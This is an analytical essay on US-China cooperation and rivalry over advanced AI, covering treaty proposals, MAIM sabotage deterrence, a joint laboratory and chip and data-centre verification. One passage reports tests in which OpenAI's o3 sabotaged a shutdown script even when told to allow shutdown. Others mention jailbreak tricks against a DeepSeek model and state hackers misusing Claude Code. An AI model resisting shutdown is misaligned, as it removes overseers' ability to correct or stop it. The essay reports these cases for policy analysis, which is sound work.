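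This argument doesn't require either government to trust the other, only that both would prefer criminals and terrorists not to have powerful AI models. A similar preference about nuclear weapons produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Nixon and Mao couldn't use their common enemy, the Soviet army, against each other, whereas either government could use a model like Mythos against the other. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor found that Chinese reactions to Mythos combined concern about the country's defences with a new urgency to build something comparable. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said the winners would be those who took the lead in building new offensive and defensive systems. A powerful model is a common enemy if terrorists get it or if it escapes control. But it is also a weapon that each government would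 like to have, and fear of such a model in other hands may strengthen that wish.

### How much would have to change

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argued in a GCSP essay of August 2026 that the United States and China may only need to recognise a common danger to start negotiating. That is probably true, but the Americans and Soviets negotiated for much of 1946 without reaching agreement. His precedents are mixed. The ozone treaty needed affordable substitutes and a trade penalty as well as a shared danger, and the last pandemic drove the United States and China further apart. He also cites the United Nations' new convention against cybercrime, which China and Russia signed in Hanoi in October 2025 but the United States did not.

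Greminger supports a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which governments would agree on definitions, minimum safeguards and ways of responding together. The definitions alone would be useful, because the lack of an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile caused much trouble in the 1970s.

Some hawkish security specialists have reached a similar position. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) recount in *Ahead of Beijing* that they went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, and came home convinced that common cause on it "is not a concession". Mark Beall, the first head of AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, then proposed a "competition floor" in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. The United States would compete as hard as it could above the floor and tighten its chip controls, while coordinating with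 China below it on weaponised and runaway AI. He concedes that Chinese companies cheat, copy American models and steal chips, but thinks cooperation can survive that because a dangerous system from a Chinese company would threaten Beijing too.

Beall's floor suits two countries that expect to remain rivals, but China may not accept where he sets it. He says everyone he met complained about the chip controls before asking to talk about managing risk.

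### Robert Wright's global community

The American journalist Robert Wright thinks such narrow cooperation won't be enough. The title of his book *The God Test* (2026) refers to the trials that gods set in scripture, in which people have to improve to be saved. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* quotes the book's central demand, that people begin to form "a true global community". Wright expects some form of worldwide control over AI to emerge in any case, either slowly through cooperation or hastily in a crisis or a coup.

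In *The God We Deserve*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, Wright explains why AI might create a global community when climate change and pandemics haven't. He argues that evolution prepared people to band together against a hostile tribe or a pack of animals, and most technological dangers look nothing like that. AI increasingly resembles another kind of mind, so it may affect people differently. Wright also finds hope in how quickly governments moved after Mythos, without a catastrophe to prompt them. Within about two months, Trump had signed an order on reviewing powerful models, after ridiculing a similar one from Biden, and Washington and Beijing had agreed to resume official talks.

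The skill Wright most wants people to learn is "cognitive empathy", which means understanding accurately how an adversary sees things, without necessarily sympathising. Americans who defend the chip controls say they fear what China would do with the chips. Wright says people in China widely believe the controls are simply meant to keep their country down, and an American official who doesn't know this will be bad at predicting how China reacts. He also tells a story, reported by newspapers in 2002, about American spies hiding listening devices in a Boeing aircraft meant for China's leader. He isn't certain it is true, but it interests him that people in China know the story and most Americans have never heard it.

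Cognitive empathy is a good remedy for Dean Acheson's mistake of assuming that only a guilty country could object to NATO. But people can understand a rival's grievances and still badly misjudge its plans, as the British leaders who took Hitler's grievances seriously did. Wright's advice is safe only for people prepared to discover that the rival really is hostile.

He also hopes that trade, travel and joint science will produce "organic transparency", an informal sense of what the other country is doing. Americans had such a sense of Britain and France during the Cold War, but those countries were allies. The Soviet Union hid a vast germ-weapons programme behind what looked like a drug company. People with good contacts in China bring back useful information, but many Americans in the AI industry don't believe what they report about China's priorities.

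A more basic problem is that the change Wright hopes for may come too slowly. The Bayesian Investor review compares his hope to a Dr. Seuss story, in which the hearts of today's political leaders would have to grow three sizes before disaster struck, though the reviewer still thinks an outside threat might dissolve some tribal quarrels. Wright suggests that AI could speed up the change by helping people see one another's point of view, an idea he tried out in conversations with Google's Gemini. Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain* describes a "curious dissonance" in relying on AI models to save people from AI models. Governments can't plan on a moral awakening, but their negotiators could already use cognitive empathy, the ability to understand another side's point of view.

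### Ferguson's case for arms control

Niall Ferguson was urging détente with China in October 2022, before AI was his main reason for it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, makes AI central to his argument. He sees two races with almost no rules, one among a handful of American companies and one between the superpowers. He compares the companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather* and wants them to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also wants the superpowers to reach an arms control agreement that includes AI.

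His main worry is what an American lead might provoke. He wrote in June that the United States would have models as powerful as Mythos for at least six months while China had none, and he compared this to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Xi might reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and move first against Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Without invading, China could start collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to stop it. Ferguson thinks such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume, partly because American forces had used up so many munitions in their war with Iran.

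Ferguson therefore wants the United States to restrain itself and to join China in keeping Mythos-level models from spreading. He adds that the United States can't afford an arms race, since it has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024. He is not sure that Trump or his successor is a good enough negotiator to achieve any of this.

The weakest part of Ferguson's argument is his account of what Xi fears, which is mostly inference. He cites an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that calls for research on the risks of frontier technologies. Chen could have written that without expecting an attack. But the argument doesn't require Xi to be certain of one. A moderate fear would be enough to make waiting look dangerous, as it does for the declining state in Fearon's model.

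### The case against any treaty

Dodge and Hochberg, writing in July 2026, think an AI treaty would be a disastrous mistake. They expect China to sign one intending to break it. American law would hold American companies to the terms, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed them.

The party can control its companies when it wants to. Under a Chinese standard that Wong and Fedasiuk describe, developers must sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and reject the whole source if more than 5 percent are "illegal and negative". The American government, for its part, does not always follow the standards it sets for others, as Trump showed when he left the Iran agreement. When reporters asked him about Chinese spying after his summit with Xi in May 2026, he replied, "We spy like hell on them too" (Nextgov, *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying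 between US, China*, 2026). Spying breaks no treaty, but the remark makes it harder to present Washington as the side that follows the rules.

Dodge and Hochberg are still right that the two systems differ in how well they keep secrets. American journalists, courts and unhappy employees expose much that their government and companies would rather hide, and China has much less of this. A treaty that left each side to police itself would therefore favour China, even if both governments signed it sincerely.

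Dodge and Hochberg also argue that nobody can count AI as inspectors count missiles. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help to design a protein, and an inspector would see no difference. That is a strong objection to limits on how people use AI, but a weaker one to limits on computing power, because Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to keep chips and cloud computing away from China. To do that, officials have to know where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg report that the present controls leak badly. Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Such leaks weaken a policy of denial as much as they would weaken a treaty.

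Their historical examples are the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, and the Soviet record on arms control. They say the other powers knew that Germany was violating Versailles but lacked the will to act. Better inspection wouldn't have helped, and the same lack of will could undermine export controls. Soviet compliance depended largely on what Americans could see. Moscow kept to the limits on missile silos, which satellites could count, but secretly broke the ban on germ weapons, which nobody could inspect. Dodge and Hochberg also point out that an honest country stops learning about a weapon it has given up, while a cheat goes on learning. This fits the germ-weapons case well, since Western intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme.

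Dodge and Hochberg accept more of the shared danger than their conclusion suggests. They describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg infer that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", and yet recommend that the United States go as quickly as possible. Speed might keep America ahead of China, but it would not stop an American model from resisting shutdown.

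### China is behind, so what does it want?

Both camps start from the fact that China trails in the most advanced models. Ferguson concludes that China needs limits now because it is exposed to American pre-emption. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that it wants limits to slow the leader while it catches up. Some Chinese writers instead stress the need to close the gap. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, opens by quoting Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, who describes American military research and concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up".

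All three motives could be present at once, and the terms of an agreement matter more than which motive is strongest. Suppose China is nine months behind and both governments promise not to train anything more powerful than today's best American model. China would catch up after nine months even if both kept their word, so Dodge and Hochberg don't have to assume that China would cheat. If each side instead froze at its current level, America would keep its lead, but China would give up its chance to catch up, and Xi would call that containment. An agreement to keep powerful models away from criminals would leave the gap roughly unchanged.

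The Soviet Union's choices fit this pattern. In 1946, when Stalin was far behind, he rejected a plan that would have stopped his bomb project. Moscow accepted limits on its own missiles only in 1972, once it had roughly caught up. Ferguson argues that China differs from the Soviet Union because it is vulnerable now. But the Soviet Union also signed the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it was still behind, and neither stopped its build-up. A trailing power can want agreements, as long as they don't stop it from catching up.

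That makes Ferguson's proposal to stop the spread of Mythos-level models more promising than a general limit on AI. A serious difficulty is that China had no Mythos-level model in June 2026, so it would have joined as one of the countries that must go without, whereas the Soviet Union joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear power. China would have had good reason to build a model first and sign afterwards, as it did with nuclear weapons.

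Beall told a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," a hint of how some people in Beijing see the precedent.

China's requests are probably the best evidence of what it wants. It would ask for chips if it mainly wanted to catch up, and for hotlines, promises of restraint in cyberspace and limits on the strongest American models if it mainly feared an attack. Chinese participants turned to the chip controls in Geneva in 2024 and again with Beall in 2026, which supports the critics. But their request to discuss managing risk was new, and is what we would expect if Ferguson is right.

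### What the hopeful take for granted

Many scientists in both countries fear losing control of AI. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a speaker reports that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. It is less clear whether their rulers do, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, has collected evidence that China's leaders now agree with the scientists. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control" and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI chose the quotations to make a case, and a government that wants to lead the world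 on AI rules has reason to sound concerned. But Xi's words are much stronger than anything the Chinese delegation said in Geneva.

American leaders were no more consistent. On 21 May 2026 Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks companies to voluntarily submit powerful models 30 days before release. Yet by July his officials had kept two American models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, off the market while they assessed the risks, according to Wright's *The coming US-China rapprochement* in NonZero. These delays hurt American companies, which makes them better evidence of real fear than any speech.

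Even rulers who are afraid of AI may fear different dangers. Wong and Fedasiuk find that Chinese regulators have so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. An official who wants AI "always under human control" might be thinking of a system that deceives its developers, or of a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre.

American officials have mixed fears as well. Ferguson quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that it would be "game over" if the United States didn't win in AI, and that somebody might use the technology to make something ten times worse than Covid. In a clip Brookings broadcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said his country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". These officials see the Chinese government as a large part of the danger. The two governments' shared fears are mostly about terrorists and criminals. A contributor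 to the ChinaFile exchange suggests starting there, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Another hopeful assumption is that agreed words will change behaviour. In 1997 Bill Clinton and the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin announced a "constructive strategic partnership". Less than two years later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington, and George W. Bush soon campaigned for president against the idea that China was a partner. Trump and Xi agreed on "constructive strategic stability" in May 2026. A critic in ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* expects Beijing to use the phrase to claim understandings that the two sides never reached, and Trump to ignore it whenever he likes. The declaration of principles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed caused similar trouble.

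Promises to keep talking are fragile too. Tech Policy Press noted before the 2026 summit that the official dialogue of May 2024 had never resumed. Beall asked the two presidents for a single sentence about shared risk and, probably more important, for a designated official on each side with the power to follow it up.

Goodwill between leaders can start a détente but is unlikely to sustain one. Trump has called his relationship with Xi "extremely good", but he must leave office in January 2029, while Xi faces no term limit. On the eve of the summit, Ferguson recalled Reagan's joke that détente was what "a farmer has with his turkey—until Thanksgiving". A future candidate could easily say the same about Trump's détente. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Xi wants to lock in a favourable truce that will outlast Trump. Later American measures against China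 could then look like breaches of that truce.

ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* compares the two men with Nixon and Brezhnev, who also liked the idea of running the world together. Nixon and Brezhnev's friendship didn't save their détente. The agreements that survived had routines that lower-level officials could run, such as the yearly naval meetings on incidents at sea.

### What the hawks take for granted

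Dodge and Hochberg treat China's hostility as fixed, citing its plans to invade Taiwan. China's aims in Taiwan may well be fixed, but its government can still change its mind about AI, and détente doesn't require more than that.

Opinions among American hawks have moved. In July 2026 Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, said it was starting to feel as if a treaty with China would "have to be on the table". As Wright explains in NonZero, Harris reasons that nobody knows how to stop users from getting round a model's safeguards, so Washington may have to hold its most powerful models back for longer, and China could use that time to race ahead. Harris thinks that leaves either a treaty that both sides can enforce and verify or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning attempts to disrupt Chinese AI without starting an open war.

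The public may be more open than the hawks to a deal with China on AI. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* cites a poll in which 77 percent said they would support a deal between Trump and China to keep AI from terrorists. The question included the benefit but no cost, so the figure probably overstates support for a real agreement.

A policy that assumes hostility can also help create it. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai describe Washington as torn between preserving its technological lead and selling chips abroad, and neither motive is defensive. If the United States denied China as much technology as it could, it would confirm this view and never find out whether China would have responded differently to a smaller threat. Some people who fear AI have given up on both governments. Alex Capri argues in the Asia Research Institute's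 *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that the superpowers have chosen self-interest over safety and that middle powers such as Canada and Australia must build the safety rules. But middle powers could do little to restrain American and Chinese companies' frontier models.

A lead may also be less safe than the hawks assume. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. A leader's products can also help its rivals. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and about four of the attacks succeeded. The chips behind the American lead come largely from Taiwan, and if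 Ferguson is right, a wider lead would give China more reason to act there.

A lead may still be useful for bargaining. Beall thinks the Geneva talks achieved nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that Chinese officials wanted to discuss risk in 2026 because Washington finally had some. But leverage helps in a negotiation only if its owner is willing to give up part of it, and Beall wants to tighten the chip controls whatever China does.

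## 2025 to mid-2026: peace through an American lead, mutual threats or joint development

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said more than most supporters of an American lead about the bargain it should produce. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies get clearly ahead in AI, even if only for a while, by moving fast, protecting its own chip supply, and keeping chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would find it better to accept the same terms and stop competing.

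Amodei called this an "entente strategy" and compared the sharing to Atoms for Peace. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the democracies without a serious rival. The Soviet Union did give up the contest after falling behind, but it had an unusual leader, and by 2014 Russia was seizing territory from Ukraine. Atoms for Peace helped India build a bomb and didn't end the American rivalry with Moscow.

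The plan assumes that the Chinese government would exploit an AI advantage ruthlessly if it got ahead, but would accept defeat peacefully if it fell far enough behind. These assumptions are compatible, since a government can be both opportunistic and cautious, but the plan depends on that caution as much as on an American lead.

In January 2026 Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* against settling for parity in AI. Today's dictators depend on people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane people will be, but AI might have no such limits. Even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population indefinitely. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China combines strong AI with autocracy and mass surveillance. He also fears that democracies will use AI against their own citizens,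 and wants legal limits on that. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and that Washington could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. By one analysis it cites, Huawei's AI chips will provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. With tighter controls, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI companies. To secure that lead, Washington would have to stop chip smuggling, close the loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curb distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of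 a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill models.

Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip tests, while one 18 months ahead could spend six months testing a model and still lead by a year. There is some evidence that Chinese companies are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

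But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. American companies are also racing one another, and being ahead of China doesn't relieve that pressure. A week after Anthropic's paper came out, Trump postponed his order on reviewing new models, treating the lead as a reason for less caution. Anthropic would also gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its figures but doesn't make them wrong.

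### What China would be agreeing to

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) described the coalition more fully. Members would share chips, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Non-democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

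Many governments might find this a good offer, but the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up tools that help keep it in power. Amodei has made the risk to its rule clear. In 2024 he hoped that democracies could offer people in autocracies information that their governments couldn't block, and in January 2026 he wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He may be right that Chinese people would be better off. But if the party expects to lose power by accepting the offer, it will hold out for as long as it can.

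It is hard to say how big a lead would be enough. If China's nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, its leaders could refuse the terms and keep trying to catch up. If they expected the American lead to grow large enough to threaten their survival, they would have reason to act first. Amodei worries that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, a danger that the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* also describes. He adds that one country might take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Chinese leaders can follow the same reasoning, which would make them more willing to take risks early.

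Ferguson fears that Xi might move against Taiwan before America can launch a cyberattack, and thinks Anthropic's figures make the island a more tempting target. The United States and Taiwan used to hint that they would destroy TSMC's chip factories if China took the island. Ferguson thinks that threat is not credible if those factories supply America's eleven-to-one advantage in compute. In *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, Wright (2026) also thinks a growing lead would increase China's incentive to strike first. He notes that even Nixon accepted limits on missile defences for a similar reason. He complains that two former Biden officials discussed Mythos for an entire podcast without mentioning an international agreement.

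*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, challenges Amodei's starting point by arguing that what matters is whether a rival is aggressive abroad, not whether it is autocratic at home. It notes Amodei's own view that Chinese people would suffer most from the party's AI, and objects that the American government had itself just invaded a sovereign country. Distinguishing aggression from autocracy is useful because a repressive government may not want to attack anyone. It doesn't settle the matter for China, though, which claims Taiwan and has put weapons on reefs that its neighbours also claim. The word "entente" is also unfortunate, because before 1914 many Germans saw the Entente of Britain, France and Russia as an attempt to encircle them, and became more willing to risk an early war.

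Misjudging the intentions of China's leaders could do great harm in either direction. If they would have settled for parity, pursuing a commanding lead would give a possible partner a reason to seize Taiwan. If they really mean to dominate other countries, giving up the lead might be an irreversible mistake. Amodei thinks the second error is much worse. The physicist Max Tegmark disagrees, arguing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that pursuing a commanding lead is against American interests whatever one's ethical preferences. He sees the contest as a race to build something that nobody knows how to control, so he thinks it hardly matters who wins.

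Much of their disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose racing for a lead cuts the chance of permanent tyranny from 20 percent to 10 but raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10 percent to 25. Racing is then a bad bet for anyone who thinks the two outcomes equally terrible, though it would be a good one if the chance of losing control rose only to 12 percent. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth.

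### Threatening to sabotage each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects any American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a new Manhattan Project to build it, but the paper argues that satellites would easily spot the project's site and that China wouldn't wait quietly for the Americans to succeed or lose control. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI models.

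They expect states to sabotage any such attempt, and they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. A rival has reason to sabotage a dangerous project even without knowing whether it will work, because it would face domination if the project succeeded and would suffer with everyone else if the makers lost control. In the earlier models, a government could only race or hold back, so a shared danger did nothing to stop a race once each side expected the other to run. Sabotage gives governments another option, and the fear that a rival will lose control of its project becomes a reason to use it.

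A government would start by spying on its rival's laboratories, then secretly corrupt the data or damage the chips used in training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. It would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and only after that to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could escape the threat by building underground. They estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and that a whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars.

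Hendrycks and colleagues borrow their rules for keeping mutual threats stable from nuclear arms control. Just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles, governments would reach formal understandings not to fortify data centres. They would build the centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, and tell each other which actions would provoke which response. They would also allow inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running chatbots.

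MAIM is attractive because it requires no trust in the rival's goodwill, but the rival must fear superintelligence, be well informed about foreign laboratories and act sensibly in a crisis. Delaney roughly estimates the odds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. That makes the chance of all three about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but a plan that depends on all three is less of a default than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

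### Why the threats are hard to read and believe

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a government could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it is more careful than it would be if it knew that NATO never would. That is a fair point, but Russia knows where the border is, and AI development has no line that clear.

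Believable threats may also be too weak to deter. Suppose a country would gain 8 from achieving dominance and lose 2 if a rival sabotaged its training run. If q is the chance of sabotage, the attempt is worth 8(1 − q) − 2q on average, so the threat deters only when q is above 0.8. If the rival would instead respond with missiles and start a war in which the country lost 24, a chance above 0.25 would be enough. But governments are much more willing to risk a cyberattack than a war with a nuclear power, so the missile threat is harder to believe.

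Secret sabotage has a further weakness, because a country that doesn't know it has been punished won't learn to stop. Training runs often fail by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides an attack, but a country whose run failed by accident might blame its rival. MAIM also needs each side to see into the other's laboratories, so, as Delaney notes, its supporters may not want American companies to adopt the strongest security. Terrorists could use the same security gaps to reach powerful models, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep away from them.

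Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the nuclear comparison is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side had weapons that would survive an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM, he argues, would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, or have good enough intelligence to justify a war. Each would study the other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

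Under MAIM, a state that misjudges a rival's data centre could start a war over it, or could fail to act before the rival finishes a sprint. The worst moments between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962 and 1983 came from misreading military movements, even though both sides had decades of practice in watching them, and neither Washington nor Moscow has much practice in judging an AI training run.

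### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would support this with openness about their intentions, restraint in using new abilities, and joint work on dangers such as terrorists designing a disease. Each would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and would improve its intelligence on the other's progress. Most of the effort would go into resilience. Governments would protect power grids and computer networks, prepare to recover from disasters, and hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. He compares protecting AI infrastructure in this way to protecting the missiles that made nuclear retaliation certain.

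His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps. One country might get far ahead in cyberattacks but not in biology, and new discoveries would take years to turn into weapons. On that view, no country would face a sudden defeat that it might try to pre-empt. Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about this, including whether the greatest risks come from a fast race or from the ambiguous period before AI reaches human level. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 10,000 copies of a capable AI researcher working around the clock. If that made progress even ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and Mazarr's shock absorbers might not be ready.

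Mazarr also says that Chinese experts don't see a moment of strategic disadvantage approaching. That may have changed after Mythos appeared in April 2026. Anthropic's paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. One analyst doesn't represent the Chinese leadership, and Anthropic had reasons to pick a vivid quotation, but the remark expresses something close to the fear Mazarr thought absent.

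His defensive measures could also alarm a rival. Dispersed and hidden data centres are harder to attack but also harder to inspect, so a rival can't tell whether a government is hiding them for safety or to prepare a sprint. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortification could cause fear. Protecting missiles was less ambiguous because both sides already had them in large numbers.

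Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would promise not to interfere with each other's programmes. If China were planning a sprint, the United States would lose time by making that promise, although continued American investment would limit the damage. The promise would also leave nobody to stop a reckless programme. If China weren't planning a sprint, the promise would do little harm. His plan would therefore do the least damage of these plans if it proved mistaken, provided that he is right about the pace.

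### A joint laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, want the United States and China to build advanced AI together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they think that disarmament is a poor fit for AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it would bring. A model is only code, though, and costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country shared its best model with the other, neither would have an advantage to fear.

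A promise to share wouldn't be enough, because either country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose that the governments merge two leading companies, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the new laboratory enough money, chips and talent to stay the best in the world. It would train one model and adapt it to each country's politics and values. The two governments would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, since even a very capable model is little use to a country that can run only a few copies. Because the countries would no longer be racing, the laboratory could take more time over safety.

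A joint laboratory would give both countries each model at the same time, which avoids the commitment problem that spoiled Reagan's offer at Reykjavik to share his missile shield. Delaney finds it difficult to imagine any American promise made before a decisive lead in AI that would bind Washington afterwards, when ordinary international pressure would no longer work. He suggests training American models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit.

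A joint laboratory would not remove the temptation to cheat. Either government could take the latest shared model home and improve it in secret. That would take a lot of chips, so the division of compute matters more than the shared code. But Washington would find an equal split very hard to accept. If the United States had 11 times as much compute as China, an equal split would cut its share of their combined total from 92 percent to 50 and give China six times what it had before. In return, China would contribute excellent researchers and a promise not to cheat. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to give up its strongest bargaining advantages first, and Washington would have the same objection here.

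Goldstein and Salib don't mind if researchers leak ideas across the Pacific, because both sides are supposed to advance together. But Anthropic's evidence suggests that some people would take more than the agreement allowed. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. American staff would also know things that the agreement didn't cover, such as how their former employers protect their systems. A thief could also pass the shared model to a third country.

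Private companies are another difficulty, because the joint laboratory would reassure both governments only while it stayed ahead of Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and every other developer. The governments would have to hold those companies back, or the laboratory would have to race them. Racing would bring back much of the pressure to neglect safety. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international laboratory only briefly, and note that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

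Amodei's objection would remain even if everyone kept the agreement. The Chinese version of the model, adapted to the party's values, could help the party repress its own people. Goldstein and Salib accept that each superpower would run its version as it liked, because they aim to prevent war and loss of control. Anyone who thinks permanent dictatorship is as bad as war will find their bargain much less attractive.

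Of these plans, a full joint laboratory would do the most damage if the United States were wrong to trust China. Washington would have given up its lead in compute and taught a rival its best methods, and it might discover a secret Chinese project too late to catch up. If Washington wrongly refused, both countries would keep spending money on a race that neither needed. Starting with a small joint project on testing models for dangerous behaviour would risk much less, but, like the Apollo–Soyuz flight, it would also reveal less about either side's intentions.

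## 2023 to 2026: what an AI agreement could and could not check

A secret project could undermine a joint laboratory or any limit on AI. Most charges of naivety are about whether a government would discover its rival's cheating in time to respond. AI shares some features with missile silos, which satellites could count, and others with the germ weapons that Biopreparat hid.

### What outsiders can see

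Chip-making is the easiest stage to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that it depends on Taiwan's TSMC, three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI runs on.) They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. China has a smaller supply chain of its own, so inspectors would have to visit Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

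Chips already in use are harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but about a million would still have no known owner. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't establish where the chip is.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about ten megawatts, and the building is small enough that its cooling towers look out of place. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to spot data centres in satellite pictures. It recognised every one above ten megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

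The table below compares how visible a site is with how fast it could train a model. The training times come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, researchers at the campaign group MIRI who drafted the treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft would cap training at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per model.

| H100 chips at the site | Power, in megawatts | What an outsider might notice | Days to do 10²⁴ operations |
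|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 | Major power lines, public reports | 0.1 |
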